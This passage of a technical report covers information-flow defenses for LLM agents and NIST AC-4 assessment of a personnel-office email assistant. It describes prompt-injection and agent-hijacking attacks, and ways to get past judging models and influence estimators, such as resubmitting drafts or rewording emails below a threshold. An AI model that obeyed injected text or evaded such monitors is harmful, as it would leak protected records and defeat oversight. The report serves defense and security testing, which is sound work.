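Whether FIDES would stop these attacks depends on its labels. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages are trusted. If an application passed an outsider's message to FIDES as the user's request, the tested email policy would allow the disclosure. If the application labeled the message untrusted and recorded who could read the shared page, the checks should block the first and third attacks. Semantic Obfuscation is harder to stop with a confidentiality rule because it leaks information through the choice of what to delete,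 but a rule preventing untrusted text from causing deletions would block it.

### How FlowSeal makes its decision

FlowSeal's interceptor is ordinary code that checks every outgoing tool call. It allows messages to trusted recipients and blocks messages to blacklisted ones. For other recipients, it sends the proposed text and the relevant protected records to a separate model, which returns "safe" or "blocked".

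FlowSeal marks all protected records as potentially involved from the start, so its labels alone cannot separate a harmless message from a revealing one. Shim and colleagues therefore use a model to decide whether to release a message, which FIDES does not. Their confidentiality theorem excludes cases where this checking model makes a mistake, and they report that paraphrased secrets are its main weakness. When they replaced the model with a rule that allowed everything, the first attack leaked 24.9% of items. A rule that blocked everything cut this to 1.3%, but the assistant then completed none of the harmless tasks, compared with 72.4% for the full system.

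A similar checker could help the personnel office when a draft carries a CUI label but reveals nothing from the file. The checker would then be a regrading mechanism, and AC-16(9) would require the agency to validate it. Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their threat model, but a draft could carry an outsider's words to the checking model. The agency would therefore need to test whether those words could change the model's answer.

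### Checking authority for each argument

FIDES allows or blocks tool calls based on labels, but even a fully trusted source may not have authorized a particular action. Two more recent designs also check whether the action was authorized.

Li and colleagues' PACE system first locks a tool call's arguments so that they can't change during the check. It then compares each argument with values the agent has already handled and builds a graph of where the arguments came from. PACE looks for a path from untrusted or protected data to an unsafe effect and, if it finds one, chooses the least burdensome available action that would cut the path. It also compares each effect of the call with permissions derived from the user's authenticated request. Model-generated text cannot create or widen a permission. If the specialist asked only for a draft, the assistant would have no permission to send it.

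Paraphrasing can defeat both this graph and PACE's search for protected values, because PACE may treat a reworded sentence from a personnel file as a new value with no history. FIDES would keep the label on the reworded sentence.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) requires separate authority for the fields that control an action, its exact effect, and the decision to act at all. In the paper's example, an agent may use an error log to identify which file needs repair, but not as approval for the repair. Trusted code can validate a value from an untrusted source and release it for one named field.

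The personnel office could use such a release for its exception for replies. Trusted code would copy the original sender's address into the recipient field, and the release would not authorize attachments or a second email. The system records the exact action in a manifest, and all three kinds of authority must refer to that manifest. Running the action uses up the permission to act, so a replayed call fails.

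| System | What it labels or traces | What it checks before a call | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | The conversation, stored values, calls and arguments | Labels against the tool's policy | Wrong labels, weak policies, and leaks through the choice of action |
| FlowSeal | Protected records and recipients | The recipient's status, then a model's comparison of the text with the records | Mistakes by the checking model |
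| PACE | The origin of each argument | Paths from risky data, and permission from the user's request | Rewritten text, and effects missing from a tool's description |
| Context-to-Execution Integrity | Everything that influenced a protected field or the decision to act | Authority for the fields, the effect and the action | Incomplete validation rules or records of influence |

Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three models. On AgentDojo, the most successful group of attacks worked between 48% and 100% of the time without a defense and between 0% and 8.1% with PACE, while the task completion rate fell by less than three percentage points. In a separate test of PACE's components on fewer cases, the permission check accounted for most of the security gain, but the completion rate on one benchmark fell from 66.7% to 33.3%.

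These results come from a looser version of PACE than the one its proofs cover. The tested version can restore a call that the path check blocked if the permission check accepts it, and it can repair a call without rechecking it.

Santos-Grueiro ran 720 AgentDojo episodes and 400 episodes with a coding agent. He observed no unauthorized action in the coding episodes, and the agent safely completed the task in 231 of them. Of the other 169 episodes, 73 failed because the software could not parse the model's output, 61 had no authorization for the proposed effect, and 35 ran with authorization but still did not complete the task.

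### Attackers who adapt

The attacks used to test FIDES did not adapt to its checks. Li and colleagues ran a small adaptive test of PACE on 30 AgentDojo cases in which the attacker wanted something the user had not authorized. An automated search, limited to 50 episodes per case, succeeded in 21 cases without a defense and in none with PACE. The model still proposed the attacker's action 157 times with PACE in place, and PACE blocked it each time.

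Those 157 proposals make the result more informative than a low attack rate alone because they show that the check worked after the model had failed. But with only 30 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate extends to 11.4%. The test also used only one model and left out attacks that stay within the user's permissions, such as an attempt to change what a reply says after the specialist has authorized sending one.

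In Li and colleagues' comparison on WASP, a benchmark for web agents, attacks succeeded between 24% and 40% of the time with FIDES but only 5% to 19% of the time without a defense. This is puzzling because a check that only blocks calls should not by itself make attacks more successful. The cause may be the labels and policies that the testers wrote for WASP, or the way the models handled hidden variables. The result still suggests that a sound algorithm can perform badly in a new setting.

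An adaptive attacker would do better to target the parts of these systems that can change a label or make an exception, such as a document mistaken for a trusted one, a yes-or-no answer that triggers an action, or a model that judges drafts. FlowSeal gives an attacker repeated chances to get past the judging model, because the assistant can rewrite a blocked message and resubmit it. If the model wrongly passed each draft with an independent 2% probability, at least one of ten drafts would get through about 18% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

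### Dynamic flow control under AC-4(3)

AC-4(3), "Dynamic Information Flow Control", covers policies that allow or forbid flows as conditions change. NIST's examples include a new threat, a more urgent mission and the detection of a harmful event. A conversation's label may change after the assistant reads an email, but the policy applied to it stays the same, so the agency could more safely claim AC-4(1), which covers labels, for checking that label.

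To meet AC-4(3), an agency could write a policy that suspends all email to outside recipients when its security staff detect an attack. The change would have to reach calls already in progress. PACE rechecks the versions of its policy and recorded state just before a call runs and cancels the call if either has changed. Santos-Grueiro includes the policy version in the manifest, so an authorization issued under an old policy no longer works. But PACE's check covers only one running process, so an agency that ran the assistant on several servers would need another way to update them together.

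### Human review under AC-4(9)

For AC-4(9), NIST suggests human review when a fully automated decision is not possible. The agency could send any tool call that fails a label check to a reviewer, since a draft may carry a CUI label but contain nothing sensitive.

The approval must come through a channel that an outsider cannot write to. In one of the earlier attacks that Shim and colleagues describe, the attacker sends a fake consent message in the record owner's name and then cites it in a request. Under Santos-Grueiro's design, an approval also applies to only one manifest, so the assistant cannot change the recipient after the reviewer agrees.

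People may approve too readily, especially if the system asks often. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue and social engineering, and the CaMeL paper raises a similar concern, but these are warnings, not measurements of how reviewers behave. In one FlowSeal test, a simulated record owner had instructions to consent to every request. FlowSeal asked for consent an average of 0.71 times per run, compared with 0.92 to 1.01 for four other defenses, but it released only 32.7% of the records it should have, compared with 61% to 86% for the others. The test does not show whether a tired employee would notice a bad request.

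There could be many reviews. In the banking part of AgentDojo, 44% of tasks require the agent to choose its next step based on data it has read, and many of those would fail a label check. Having the specialist type the recipient's address may be safer than asking her to click "approve", because she has to think about whom she is answering. She could still copy the address from the outsider's email, however.

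## Can labels be narrowed by measuring which source influenced an output?

Conservative labels block many harmless actions because an outside email stays in the context long after it stops mattering. If software could establish that the email did not affect an output, it could drop the email's label and let the assistant continue. In the five-step session described earlier, the second notice of the office's opening hours could then go out. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure influence. Running the model again without the source best supports enforcement. The other methods produce estimates, which are better suited to review than to blocking.

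### Removing sources and running the model again

The idea comes from Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*. Their software first runs the model on the full context to get an answer. It then tries less restrictive labels, and for each one it calculates how likely the model would be to write the same answer from only the segments that the label permits.

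The calculation uses perplexity, which measures how much an answer surprises the model. If the model gives the answer's n tokens the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A perplexity of 1 means the model assigned every token a probability of 1. A less restrictive label is accepted if removing the other segments raises the perplexity by no more than a chosen tolerance, λ.

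Suppose the specialist asks how much leave an employee has left. The context contains the office's leave policy (public, trusted), the personnel file (CUI, trusted) and an unrelated outside email (public, untrusted). The model answers "12 days", and the agency has set λ to 0.2. The test might go as follows, with invented probabilities.

| Segments kept | Label | Average probability per token | Perplexity | Increase | Result |
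|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | (CUI, untrusted) | 0.90 | 1.11 | | |
| Policy and file | (CUI, trusted) | 0.85 | 1.18 | 0.07 | Passes |
| Policy and email | (public, untrusted) | 0.20 | 5.00 | 3.89 | Fails |
| Policy only | (public, trusted) | 0.16 | 6.25 | 5.14 | Fails |

The software then runs the model again on the policy and the file, and returns only the new answer, labeled (CUI, trusted). The assistant may email this answer to a colleague cleared for the file. Policy 2 would have blocked that email under the original label.

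The rerun makes the label reliable because the model does not read the email, so the new answer cannot contain anything from it. If the test misjudged the email's importance, the answer may be worse, but its label is still correct. This holds even if the email contained an attack, as long as the segments had the right labels to begin with.

However, the guarantee covers the text of the answer, not the decision to release it. If the assistant sends an acknowledgment only when the test lets it drop the CUI label, the recipient can learn something about the personnel file from whether one arrives. FIDES allows the same kind of leak. The agency could avoid this leak by deciding which segments to leave out before the model reads them.

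Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2 models, which are now several generations old. In one test, the model answered questions from pairs of news articles, one reliable and one not. The method found a better label in 39% to 57% of the cases where one was possible. In 19% to 30% of the cases where it changed the label, it had dropped a source that a correct answer needed. The results depended heavily on λ. Asking the model which documents it had used worked much worse. On a synthetic test with 14 documents per question, the larger model identified exactly the right sets of documents 13% of the time, compared with 86% for the perplexity test.

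With the personnel office's four labels, the software needs at most three tests and one rerun. If every document had its own label, the number of combinations could double with each added document. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES could use this kind of method, but they left it out for simplicity. The method would help the office with tasks that do not need the outside email, but not with answering that email, because the answer depends on what the email says.

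### Auditing a finished session

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a program that examines an agent's log after a session ends. It looks for paths from untrusted sources to tools that have consequences, such as an email function.

NeuroTaint first searches the tool's arguments for a unique marker it planted in the source, sequences of characters shared with the source, and passages with a similar meaning. If it finds nothing, it replaces the source with neutral text in a copy of the history and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. It also saves labels with stored notes, so it can connect an outsider's email from last week to a tool call today.

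The test set had 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, and half the scenarios contained a real flow. NeuroTaint reported 93.5% of the real flows (its recall), missing 13. It also raised 16 false alarms, so 92.1% of the flows it reported were real (its precision). The audit took an average of 0.25 seconds per unit of execution, and each question to the judging model used about 457 tokens.

NeuroTaint raised false alarms in all 14 scenarios where the output merely shared a topic with the untrusted source. Every reply the personnel office writes shares a topic with the email it answers, so NeuroTaint's precision could be much lower there. Ten of the 13 misses were flows that NeuroTaint should have recognized by their meaning, mostly content that the agent had reworded several times.

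Cai and colleagues also report that FIDES found only 54% of the flows and raised 106 false alarms. This is weak evidence against conservative labels, which cannot miss a flow as long as every source has a label and the software keeps it. FIDES reported nothing in four frameworks and missed 25 of the 30 flows between sessions or agents, which suggests that labels were missing or lost.

### Reading the model's attention

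*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates influence from the model's attention patterns. In a transformer, information moves between tokens through attention, in which the model gives each earlier token a weight. Xu and colleagues prove that a very small change to a segment can affect the output only if later tokens attend to that segment. But a model can attend to text without using it, and text that receives very little attention can still decide the output. Sightline therefore learns from labeled examples which attention patterns indicate that the model used the text.

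It then sets a threshold to limit how many real flows it misses. If α is the permitted share of misses and n is the number of known flows in the calibration data, Sightline uses the kth-lowest score among them, where

k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋.

With 1,000 known flows and α = 1%, k is 10, so Sightline drops a source's label only if the source scores below the tenth-lowest known flow.

Xu and colleagues tested this on prompts from open-source programs in 2,103 groups of related repositories. They could not record real inputs, so they used a language model to generate plausible ones and three other models to judge which inputs each output reflected. With α at 1%, Sightline missed about 1% of the real flows and removed 44% to 66% of the false ones, depending on the model it examined.

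Only 12% to 14% of the inputs in these programs did not reach the output, so a rule that labels every output with every input would have a precision of about 87%. By a rough calculation, Sightline raises this to between 91% and 96%, with a recall of about 99%. Sightline takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call. If an agency rents a model and cannot see its attention weights, it can run a small open model on the same text instead, with similar accuracy on average.

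Xu and colleagues also tested Sightline on 120 tool-calling steps from AgentDojo sessions under attack. With α at 5%, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, and a rule against acting on untrusted text still blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack. This is the best evidence so far that estimated labels could support enforcement, but the number of attacks was small, and none were designed to deceive Sightline.

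### Graded labels

A label could also state how much each source contributed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests this as one way to prevent every output from ending up with every label. The proposal draws on quantitative information flow, which measures how far an output reduces uncertainty about a secret:

I(S; Y) = H(S) − H(S | Y).

H(S) is the uncertainty about the secret S, in bits, and H(S | Y) is the uncertainty that remains after someone sees the output Y. *GIF* (2026) adapts the idea to language models by slightly changing the numbers that represent a segment and measuring how much the probabilities of the next token change.

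The agency would then have to decide how many bits are acceptable, and even a small number can be a serious leak. Suppose 5% of employees have a disciplinary case on file. An answer that reveals whether a particular employee has one carries only 0.29 bits on average, so a limit of half a bit would let the assistant reveal this about everyone. An outsider also needs only one bit to choose between two recipients. When a program endorses a category from a fixed list, as in the LLMbda example, a small number of bits is safer because the agency has already approved every possible value.

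GIF's signal also weakens when the model is confident. Xu and colleagues prove that it shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the most likely token, even if the source determined that token. They compared how often each method scored a randomly chosen real flow above a false one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. On the most confident fifth of outputs, the rate was 63% to 75% for an adapted version of GIF and 91% to 96% for Sightline. Short decisions, such as whether to send an email, can easily fall into that group.

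### How influence escapes the estimates

The specialist notices when a conservative label is too strict, because the assistant refuses a harmless request. But if an estimate misses an influence, the email goes out with a trusted label and nobody has a reason to check it. If outside text influenced 500 outputs in a month, a 1% miss rate would leave about five of them mislabeled.

An attacker could do much better than that average. Sightline's limit on misses assumes that new calls resemble those in the calibration data, but an attacker can write an email unlike any of them. Xu and colleagues construct a mathematical example in which a source receives about two billionths of the attention, yet changing it reverses the output. They found nothing like it in their data, but the data did not come from people trying to produce such cases. An outsider could practice on an open model, rewording an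 email until its score fell below the threshold.

Averaging over a whole output can also hide a source's influence on a few important tokens. Suppose the assistant writes a 200-token tool call in which five tokens are the recipient's address, supplied by an outsider's email. The model gives each address token a probability of 0.95 with the email in its context and 0.01 without it. The other 195 tokens each have a probability of 0.90 either way. Removing the email raises the perplexity from 1.11 to 1.24, which is within the tolerance of 0.2, so the untrusted label would be removed.

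The rerun prevents harm here because the model is very unlikely to write the attacker's address again. If a developer skipped the rerun to save time and kept the original tool call, the assistant would send the message to the attacker with a trusted label.

Tests that remove one source at a time also miss some joint effects. If two emails contain the same instruction, either is enough to cause the action, so removing just one changes nothing and the test finds that neither matters. Xu and colleagues tested this by adding two extra copies of a value to a prompt. Single removal then ranked the original above an irrelevant passage only 54–69% of the time, down from 93–97% and close to guessing. NeuroTaint has the same weakness because it asks the judging model about replacing one source at a time. Siddiqui and colleagues' method removes all the untrusted segments together, so duplicates can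 cause this error only if one copy is wrongly labeled as trusted.

### Using estimates for review

These weaknesses matter less if the system still blocks outputs based on conservative labels and people use the estimates only to choose which sources to inspect. When a label check stops an email, an estimate could show the reviewer which source probably affected it. But the reviewer should not treat a low score as clearance, because an attacker may have deliberately caused it.

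Cai and colleagues tested language models as reviewers of the 203 flows that NeuroTaint had flagged. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 4.6, blocked 179 of the 187 real flows and none of the 16 false alarms. It never saw another 13 real flows that NeuroTaint had missed, so the combined system missed 21 of 200. The system would be a poor sole safeguard, but it could be useful for auditing emails that had already passed a label check.

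Influence estimates can also expose labeling mistakes. If NeuroTaint traces an output labeled "trusted" back to an outside email, the software may have lost a label or assigned the wrong one. If this kind of audit misses an influence, the office is no less protected than it was before.

### Estimated labels under AC-4(1)

AC-4(1) lets an organization choose the attributes for its flow decisions and does not require them to be error-free. An agency could therefore record a source's estimated influence as a security attribute. But using a low score to remove another label is regrading, so an agency that has selected AC-16(9) would have to validate the estimator. Tests on ordinary email would be weak evidence of how it handles hostile email.

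Policy 2 also forbids outside text from causing a send, and it makes no allowance for a 1% miss rate. The agency would have to write that allowance into its policy, and the authorizing official would have to accept the risk. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise requires that a policy authorize any relaxation and that the system keep enforcing that policy at run time.

An answer from a rerun fits AC-4(1) more easily because its label comes from the segments the model read. When influence is only estimated, the agency could define the influence score as a separate attribute that may add a restriction but never remove one.

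## Can an assessor test that the flow rules are enforced?

An assessor can test most of the personnel assistant's flow rules thoroughly if ordinary code enforces them. For a language model or a trained detector, testing gives only a failure rate, which holds only for attacks like those tested.

Suppose the agency has selected AC-4(1) for labels and AC-4(8) for filters. A policy monitor, ordinary code outside the model, checks labels before each tool call. A trained detector screens incoming email. The specialist types recipients' addresses into a field the model cannot write to.

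### The assessment procedure

NIST publishes assessment procedures for its controls in SP 800-53A. NIST (2022) issued the current edition, Revision 5, in January of that year. It withdrew the previous edition, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (2014), a year later, so assessors should not take procedures from it. FedRAMP's *Full Rev5 Control Reference* uses the electronic edition, which combines the controls with their assessment procedures. NIST last modified that edition, now at release 5.2.0, on May 11, 2026.

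Each procedure consists of determination statements, which follow the text of the control. The assessor decides whether each statement is true, checking that the agency filled in each blank and that the system does what the completed text requires.

| Requirement | What the agency must have defined | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|
| AC-4 | Its flow policies | Enforce approved authorizations based on those policies, within the system and between connected systems |
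| AC-4(1) | The attributes, the information, source and destination objects, and the flow policies | Use the attributes to enforce the policies |
| AC-4(8) | The filters, the flows they cover, and what happens after a filter processing failure | Use the filters for flow decisions and take the chosen action after a failure |

NIST has separate statements for security and privacy for the two enhancements. An agency that never wrote down its flow policies would fail the part of AC-4 on definitions, even if its monitor worked perfectly.

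Assessors can examine, interview or test. NIST describes examining as reviewing, observing or analyzing something, and interviewing as talking with people to understand a system or obtain evidence. Testing means running a mechanism under set conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do.

NIST suggests what an assessor should examine, whom to interview and what to test. ATO Pathways lists the documents to examine for AC-4(21), including flow policies, design documents, configuration settings, audit records and the system security plan. The documents for AC-4 are much the same, plus the list of flows the agency has approved. For the assistant, the configuration settings include the rules that assign labels and the policy for each tool. The people to interview are administrators, security staff and developers. The mechanisms to test are those that enforce the policy, here the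 monitor and, for AC-4(8), the filters.

### Depth and coverage

Assessors following the same procedure can do very different amounts of work, depending on the depth and coverage of the assessment. Depth is how closely they examine each object, and coverage is how many objects they examine and of what kinds. Each can be basic, focused or comprehensive. In its companion guide on controlled unclassified information held outside the government, NIST leaves the choice of levels to the customer for the assessment.

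At basic depth, testers know nothing about how the system works inside, so they would type requests into the assistant and watch what it sends. If no forbidden email went out, they could not tell whether the monitor had stopped it or the model had never tried to send it. At comprehensive depth, testers can read the monitor's code and send calls to it directly. An authorizing official who wants evidence of enforcement should ask for comprehensive testing of the monitor, even if basic testing is enough for the rest of the application.

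An assessor should test every tool that can send data out, because testing the email function does not detect leaks through web searches.

### Interviews and SAFE-AI

Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) warn in *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE framework, that assessors who use criteria from traditional systems may miss threats specific to AI, partly because AI systems often behave nondeterministically. SAFE-AI links these threats to SP 800-53 controls and provides interview questions with answers. It keeps the existing assessment process largely unchanged, so an agency's assessors should find it easy to adopt.

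The framework divides a system into its environment, platform, model and data, and the guidance for a control often differs among them. "Data" here means only training and tuning data. It doesn't include an outside email that enters the context during a task, so an assessor who works through the four elements could overlook the email. Examining it fits most naturally under the platform, which includes the application software that assembles the context.

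For the personnel assistant, useful questions would include:

- Which code labels an incoming email, and can anything in the email change the label?
- Which accounts hold the password or key for the mail server?
- Who approved the list of permitted flows, and when?
- What happens to new email if the detector stops?
- How does the office learn that its provider has changed the model?

The assessor should test the developer's answers. For example, if the developer says that only the monitor can reach the mail server, the assessor should try to reach it from somewhere else.

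### A test plan for the personnel assistant

NIST once offered worked examples, called assessment cases, for Revision 3 of its catalog, but it will not develop any for Revision 4 or later of SP 800-53A. Assessors may still use the old ones as models. The agency's assessors therefore have to write their own plan. They should run it on a separate copy of the system, with outside mailboxes they control and fictional employees, so that a failed test does not disclose anyone's records.

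| Test | Expected result | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| **Planted records.** Ask the assistant to email a fictional CUI file to an outside mailbox and to a cleared colleague | The monitor blocks the outside email and allows the internal one | Monitor decisions, mail server log, contents of both mailboxes |
| **Test emails.** Send ordinary questions and planted instructions from an outside account | The software labels every email untrusted, and none of them causes a send or supplies a recipient | The emails, execution traces, and a count of forbidden calls the model proposed |
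| **Direct calls.** Send the monitor every combination of labels and destinations | Its decisions match the approved table | Test script, full output, version of the monitor |
| **Bypass.** Use the assistant's own account to contact the mail server and other outside services directly | Every attempt fails | Account permissions, network rules, records of refused connections |
| **Bad labels.** Remove one label, alter another in transit, and write "internal" in an outsider's subject line | The monitor refuses calls with missing or altered labels, and the software ignores the subject line | Labels before and after, signature errors, monitor decisions |
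| **Stopped filter.** Stop the detector, make it time out, and send a file it cannot read | Unscreened email stays in quarantine | Quarantine records, service logs, times of the stop and restart |

The plan includes permitted flows because a monitor that blocked everything would otherwise pass. The colleague should receive the planted file, and the specialist should be able to send the office's opening hours to an outside address she types.

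Each planted file should contain a phrase that appears nowhere else, such as the name of an invented clinic. The assessor can then search outgoing mail, web searches and image requests for it. If the phrase doesn't turn up, the model may still have leaked the file in paraphrase, so the assessor should also read what arrived in the outside mailbox.

For the test emails, the assessor needs to record both what the model proposed and what the system did. Suppose the model proposes a forbidden send in 12 of 300 runs and the monitor blocks all 12. The other 288 runs are evidence about the model, but they don't test whether the monitor blocks forbidden calls, because there were none to block. The plan therefore also includes sending calls directly to the monitor.

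The bypass test should cover every outgoing route in the agency's inventory of flows, including links that the specialist's browser fetches automatically. If the assistant's account can log in to the mail server, the monitor does not control email.

The stopped-filter test checks part (b) of AC-4(8), which covers what happens after a failure. The assessor should also stop the monitor and confirm that no email goes out. AC-4(10) lets privileged administrators disable filters in specified conditions. If the agency has selected it, the assessor could also try to disable the detector from an ordinary account and under conditions the agency has not approved.

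### What an assessor can check completely

The monitor's decision for one tool depends on a short list of inputs. For the email function, the label on the call can be trusted, untrusted or missing, and so can the label on the recipient's address. The label on the body can be public, CUI or missing. The recipient can be an outsider or a colleague cleared for the file. That gives

3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations.

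Policy 2 requires a trusted call and a trusted address, and Policy 1 keeps CUI from outsiders. If the monitor also rejects any call with a missing label, it should allow exactly three combinations (public text to an outsider, public text to the colleague, and CUI to the colleague) and block the other 51. A script can test all 54 in seconds.

This test is complete only if nothing else affects the decision. The assessor should read the code to confirm that the monitor does not also consider the message's wording or reuse an earlier approval, and that nobody can change the call after the monitor checks it and before it is sent.

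More detailed labels need more tests. If each label is a set drawn from ten types of record, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible labels and 1,048,576 pairs of source and destination, which a computer can still test. With many more record types, developers could instead prove that the code follows the rule for comparing labels.

| Part of the system | How to check it | Strongest result |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's decisions | Try every combination and read the code | Correct for every combination of labels |
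| Routes to outside services | Compare accounts and network rules with the inventory, and try each route | No bypass in the configuration the assessor examined |
| Labels on stored records | Check the labeling code and a sample of records | Code follows its rules, with an estimated rate of wrong labels |
| Detector | Send it attacks and harmless email | Rates of misses and false alarms on that email |
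| Model's resistance | Attack it repeatedly | A success rate for those attackers |

An assessor needs to sample the stored records because correct code can still assign the wrong label to a document, such as a former employer's letter in a personnel file. Someone has to open the sampled files and work out who wrote each document to find these errors.

### What 300 trials without a failure establish

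Suppose an assessor sends the detector 300 emails that contain attacks, and it catches them all. If it misses each attack with an independent probability p, the chance of catching 300 in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest miss rate that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence comes from setting that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The test therefore cannot rule out a miss rate of up to about 1%, or about 100 misses in 10,000 similar messages. When there are no misses, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a miss. If the detector had missed one of the 300, the limit would rise to about 1.6%.

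The trials also have to be independent. If the assessor wrote ten emails and sent each one 30 times, and the detector always treats identical emails alike, there were only ten independent trials, and the limit is about 26%.

An attacker who adapts undermines the calculation more seriously. The 1% limit applies only to messages drawn from the same population as the 300, but an attacker can keep rewriting an email until one version works and then send only that version. That email could succeed nearly 100% of the time without contradicting the test. Nasr and colleagues used this approach to beat most of the defenses they tested.

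An adaptive test is more informative, but it produces a different kind of result, such as "no success in 500 attempts by this attacker." That result covers only one attacker's efforts, and a better attacker might still succeed.

### NIST's tests of agent hijacking

NIST has measured how much new attacks can change a test result. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports experiments released in January 2025. CAISI uses "agent hijacking" to mean indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. The agents ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking on the AgentDojo benchmark.

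CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random part of AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, then tried them on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest attack that came with the benchmark. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking settings, which they weren't designed for. An outsider may therefore not need to know much about the personnel office's software to attack it.

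CAISI next looked at five things an attacker might want, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. On average, attacks succeeded 57% of the time with one attempt at each and 80% with 25 attempts.

If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost certainly succeed (1 − 0.43²⁵), so the average must combine easy targets with some that stayed hard. CAISI recommends reporting results separately for each attacker goal, because the goals also differ in how much harm they would do. In the personnel office, an assessor should not average the success rate for mailing out a CUI file with the rate for sending a note about office hours.

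The model in these tests is two years old, and its success rates do not describe current models. The method is still useful, and the code is public. NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect* extends the benchmark, and CAISI added attacks to it that send all of a user's cloud files to an unknown recipient, which is close to what the personnel office fears. CAISI's staff also spent several days improving the benchmark, partly by fixing bugs in its scenarios, so an assessor should check some results by hand before relying on the scores.

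CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that, in the public contest Dziemian and colleagues analyzed, attacks that worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. An assessor who uses existing attacks should therefore start with those that have worked on robust models, because attacks known to work only on weak models are an easy test.

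### Audit records and execution traces

AC-4(26), as reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *AC-04 Information Flow Enforcement*, requires a system to record and audit filtering actions and their results, but only for transfers between security domains. If the agency selected this enhancement, it would cover the detector's decisions when outside email reaches the mail server, but not the monitor's decisions inside the assistant. The agency can add those to the events it logs under AU-2, the control on event logging.

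A useful record of a monitor decision contains the proposed call, the label on each argument, the rule that applied, the result and the time. It should also identify the versions of the model, system prompt, tool descriptions, monitor and flow policy, so that people can tell later which system the record describes.

An assessor can use these records to check enforcement without staging an attack. Every email in the mail server's log should match one decision by the monitor to allow it. If the server sent 4,212 emails from the assistant's mailbox in a month and the monitor allowed 4,210, at least two emails bypassed the monitor.

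An execution trace covers more of the run, including the documents the agent retrieved, its tool calls and what it wrote to memory. With a trace, an assessor can follow an outsider's address from the email through a stored note to a later tool call. Application code should write the trace as events happen, because the model's own explanation of why it chose a recipient is generated text and may not match what happened.

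Traces are weaker evidence if someone could have edited them. Wang and colleagues, who reviewed 71 works in their survey, found little reporting of traces that reveal tampering or that a trusted component vouches for. One way to make tampering visible is to store a short code with each record, calculated from the record and the previous code:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ),

where H is a cryptographic hash function, for which it is impractical to find two inputs with the same result. Changing an old record changes every later code. If the agency keeps recent codes on a separate system, an assessor can recalculate them and find the alteration. The codes cannot reveal that the software left something out in the first place, so comparing the monitor's log with the mail server's is still worthwhile.

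### Findings when enforcement is partial

The Art of Service's *Assessment Objectives and Determination Statements* explains that assessors judge each determination statement "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". They have no separate grade for a control that mostly works, but they can explain in the written finding what works and what does not. When NIST announced the draft of Revision 5, it wrote that assessments are "not about checklists, simple pass/fail results".

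Suppose the monitor handles email correctly but the developers never connected it to the web search. A finding for AC-4 could read as follows.

- **Policies defined:** Satisfied.
- **Authorizations enforced:** Other than satisfied. The monitor blocked all 51 forbidden combinations for email. Web searches do not pass through it, and in 4 of 20 trials the assistant sent details from a planted CUI file to an outside search service. This breaks Policy 1.

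The authorizing official can act on a finding that identifies which records are at risk and how they could leave, for example by turning off web search until the developers fix the problem. A rating of "partially compliant" would not include those details.

An assessor may also reach "other than satisfied" because there was too little evidence, for example if a cloud provider would not show how its monitor works. The assessor should state that reason in the finding, since the remedy is to get the evidence, and the system may not need to change.

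When the evidence is a rate, the assessor's judgment depends on how the agency worded its policy. Policy 2 forbids outside text from causing a send. If a detector were the only safeguard, one successful attack would be enough for a finding of "other than satisfied". Even 300 trials without a failure would not establish that the detector enforces the rule, and the finding should describe the attacks and give the 1% limit on the failure rate. If the policy required only that the detector catch 95% of a named set of attacks, the same result would satisfy it, but the authorizing official would be accepting a much weaker rule.

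A system can also satisfy AC-4 because its policy does not cover the context window. The assessor can still report that gap to the official as a risk.

### After a model update

The 54 combinations test the monitor, so if the model is replaced, their results remain valid as long as the monitor's code, the policy and the email function have not changed. The assessor has to measure resistance to attack again, because that result depends on the model.

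The retest needs new attacks aimed at the new model. In CAISI's tests, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted previously tested attacks much better than its predecessor did, but attacks written for the upgraded version usually succeeded. In the later competition, CAISI found that robustness did not consistently increase with capability, so the agency should not assume that a more capable model is safer.

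An update can also add flows. A provider might introduce built-in web search or stored memory with the model, and either could carry data past the monitor. The agency should update its inventory and repeat the bypass tests. If the new model formats tool calls differently, the assessor should confirm that the monitor still reads every argument.

Tuning the model on the office's own records creates another risk. Kressel and colleagues advise that if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, the agency must assume the information is now part of the model. A version tuned on personnel files would therefore need protection as CUI, and copying it to another office would be a flow that Policy 1 might forbid. A model that only reads the files in its context does not create this risk, because the model does not change.

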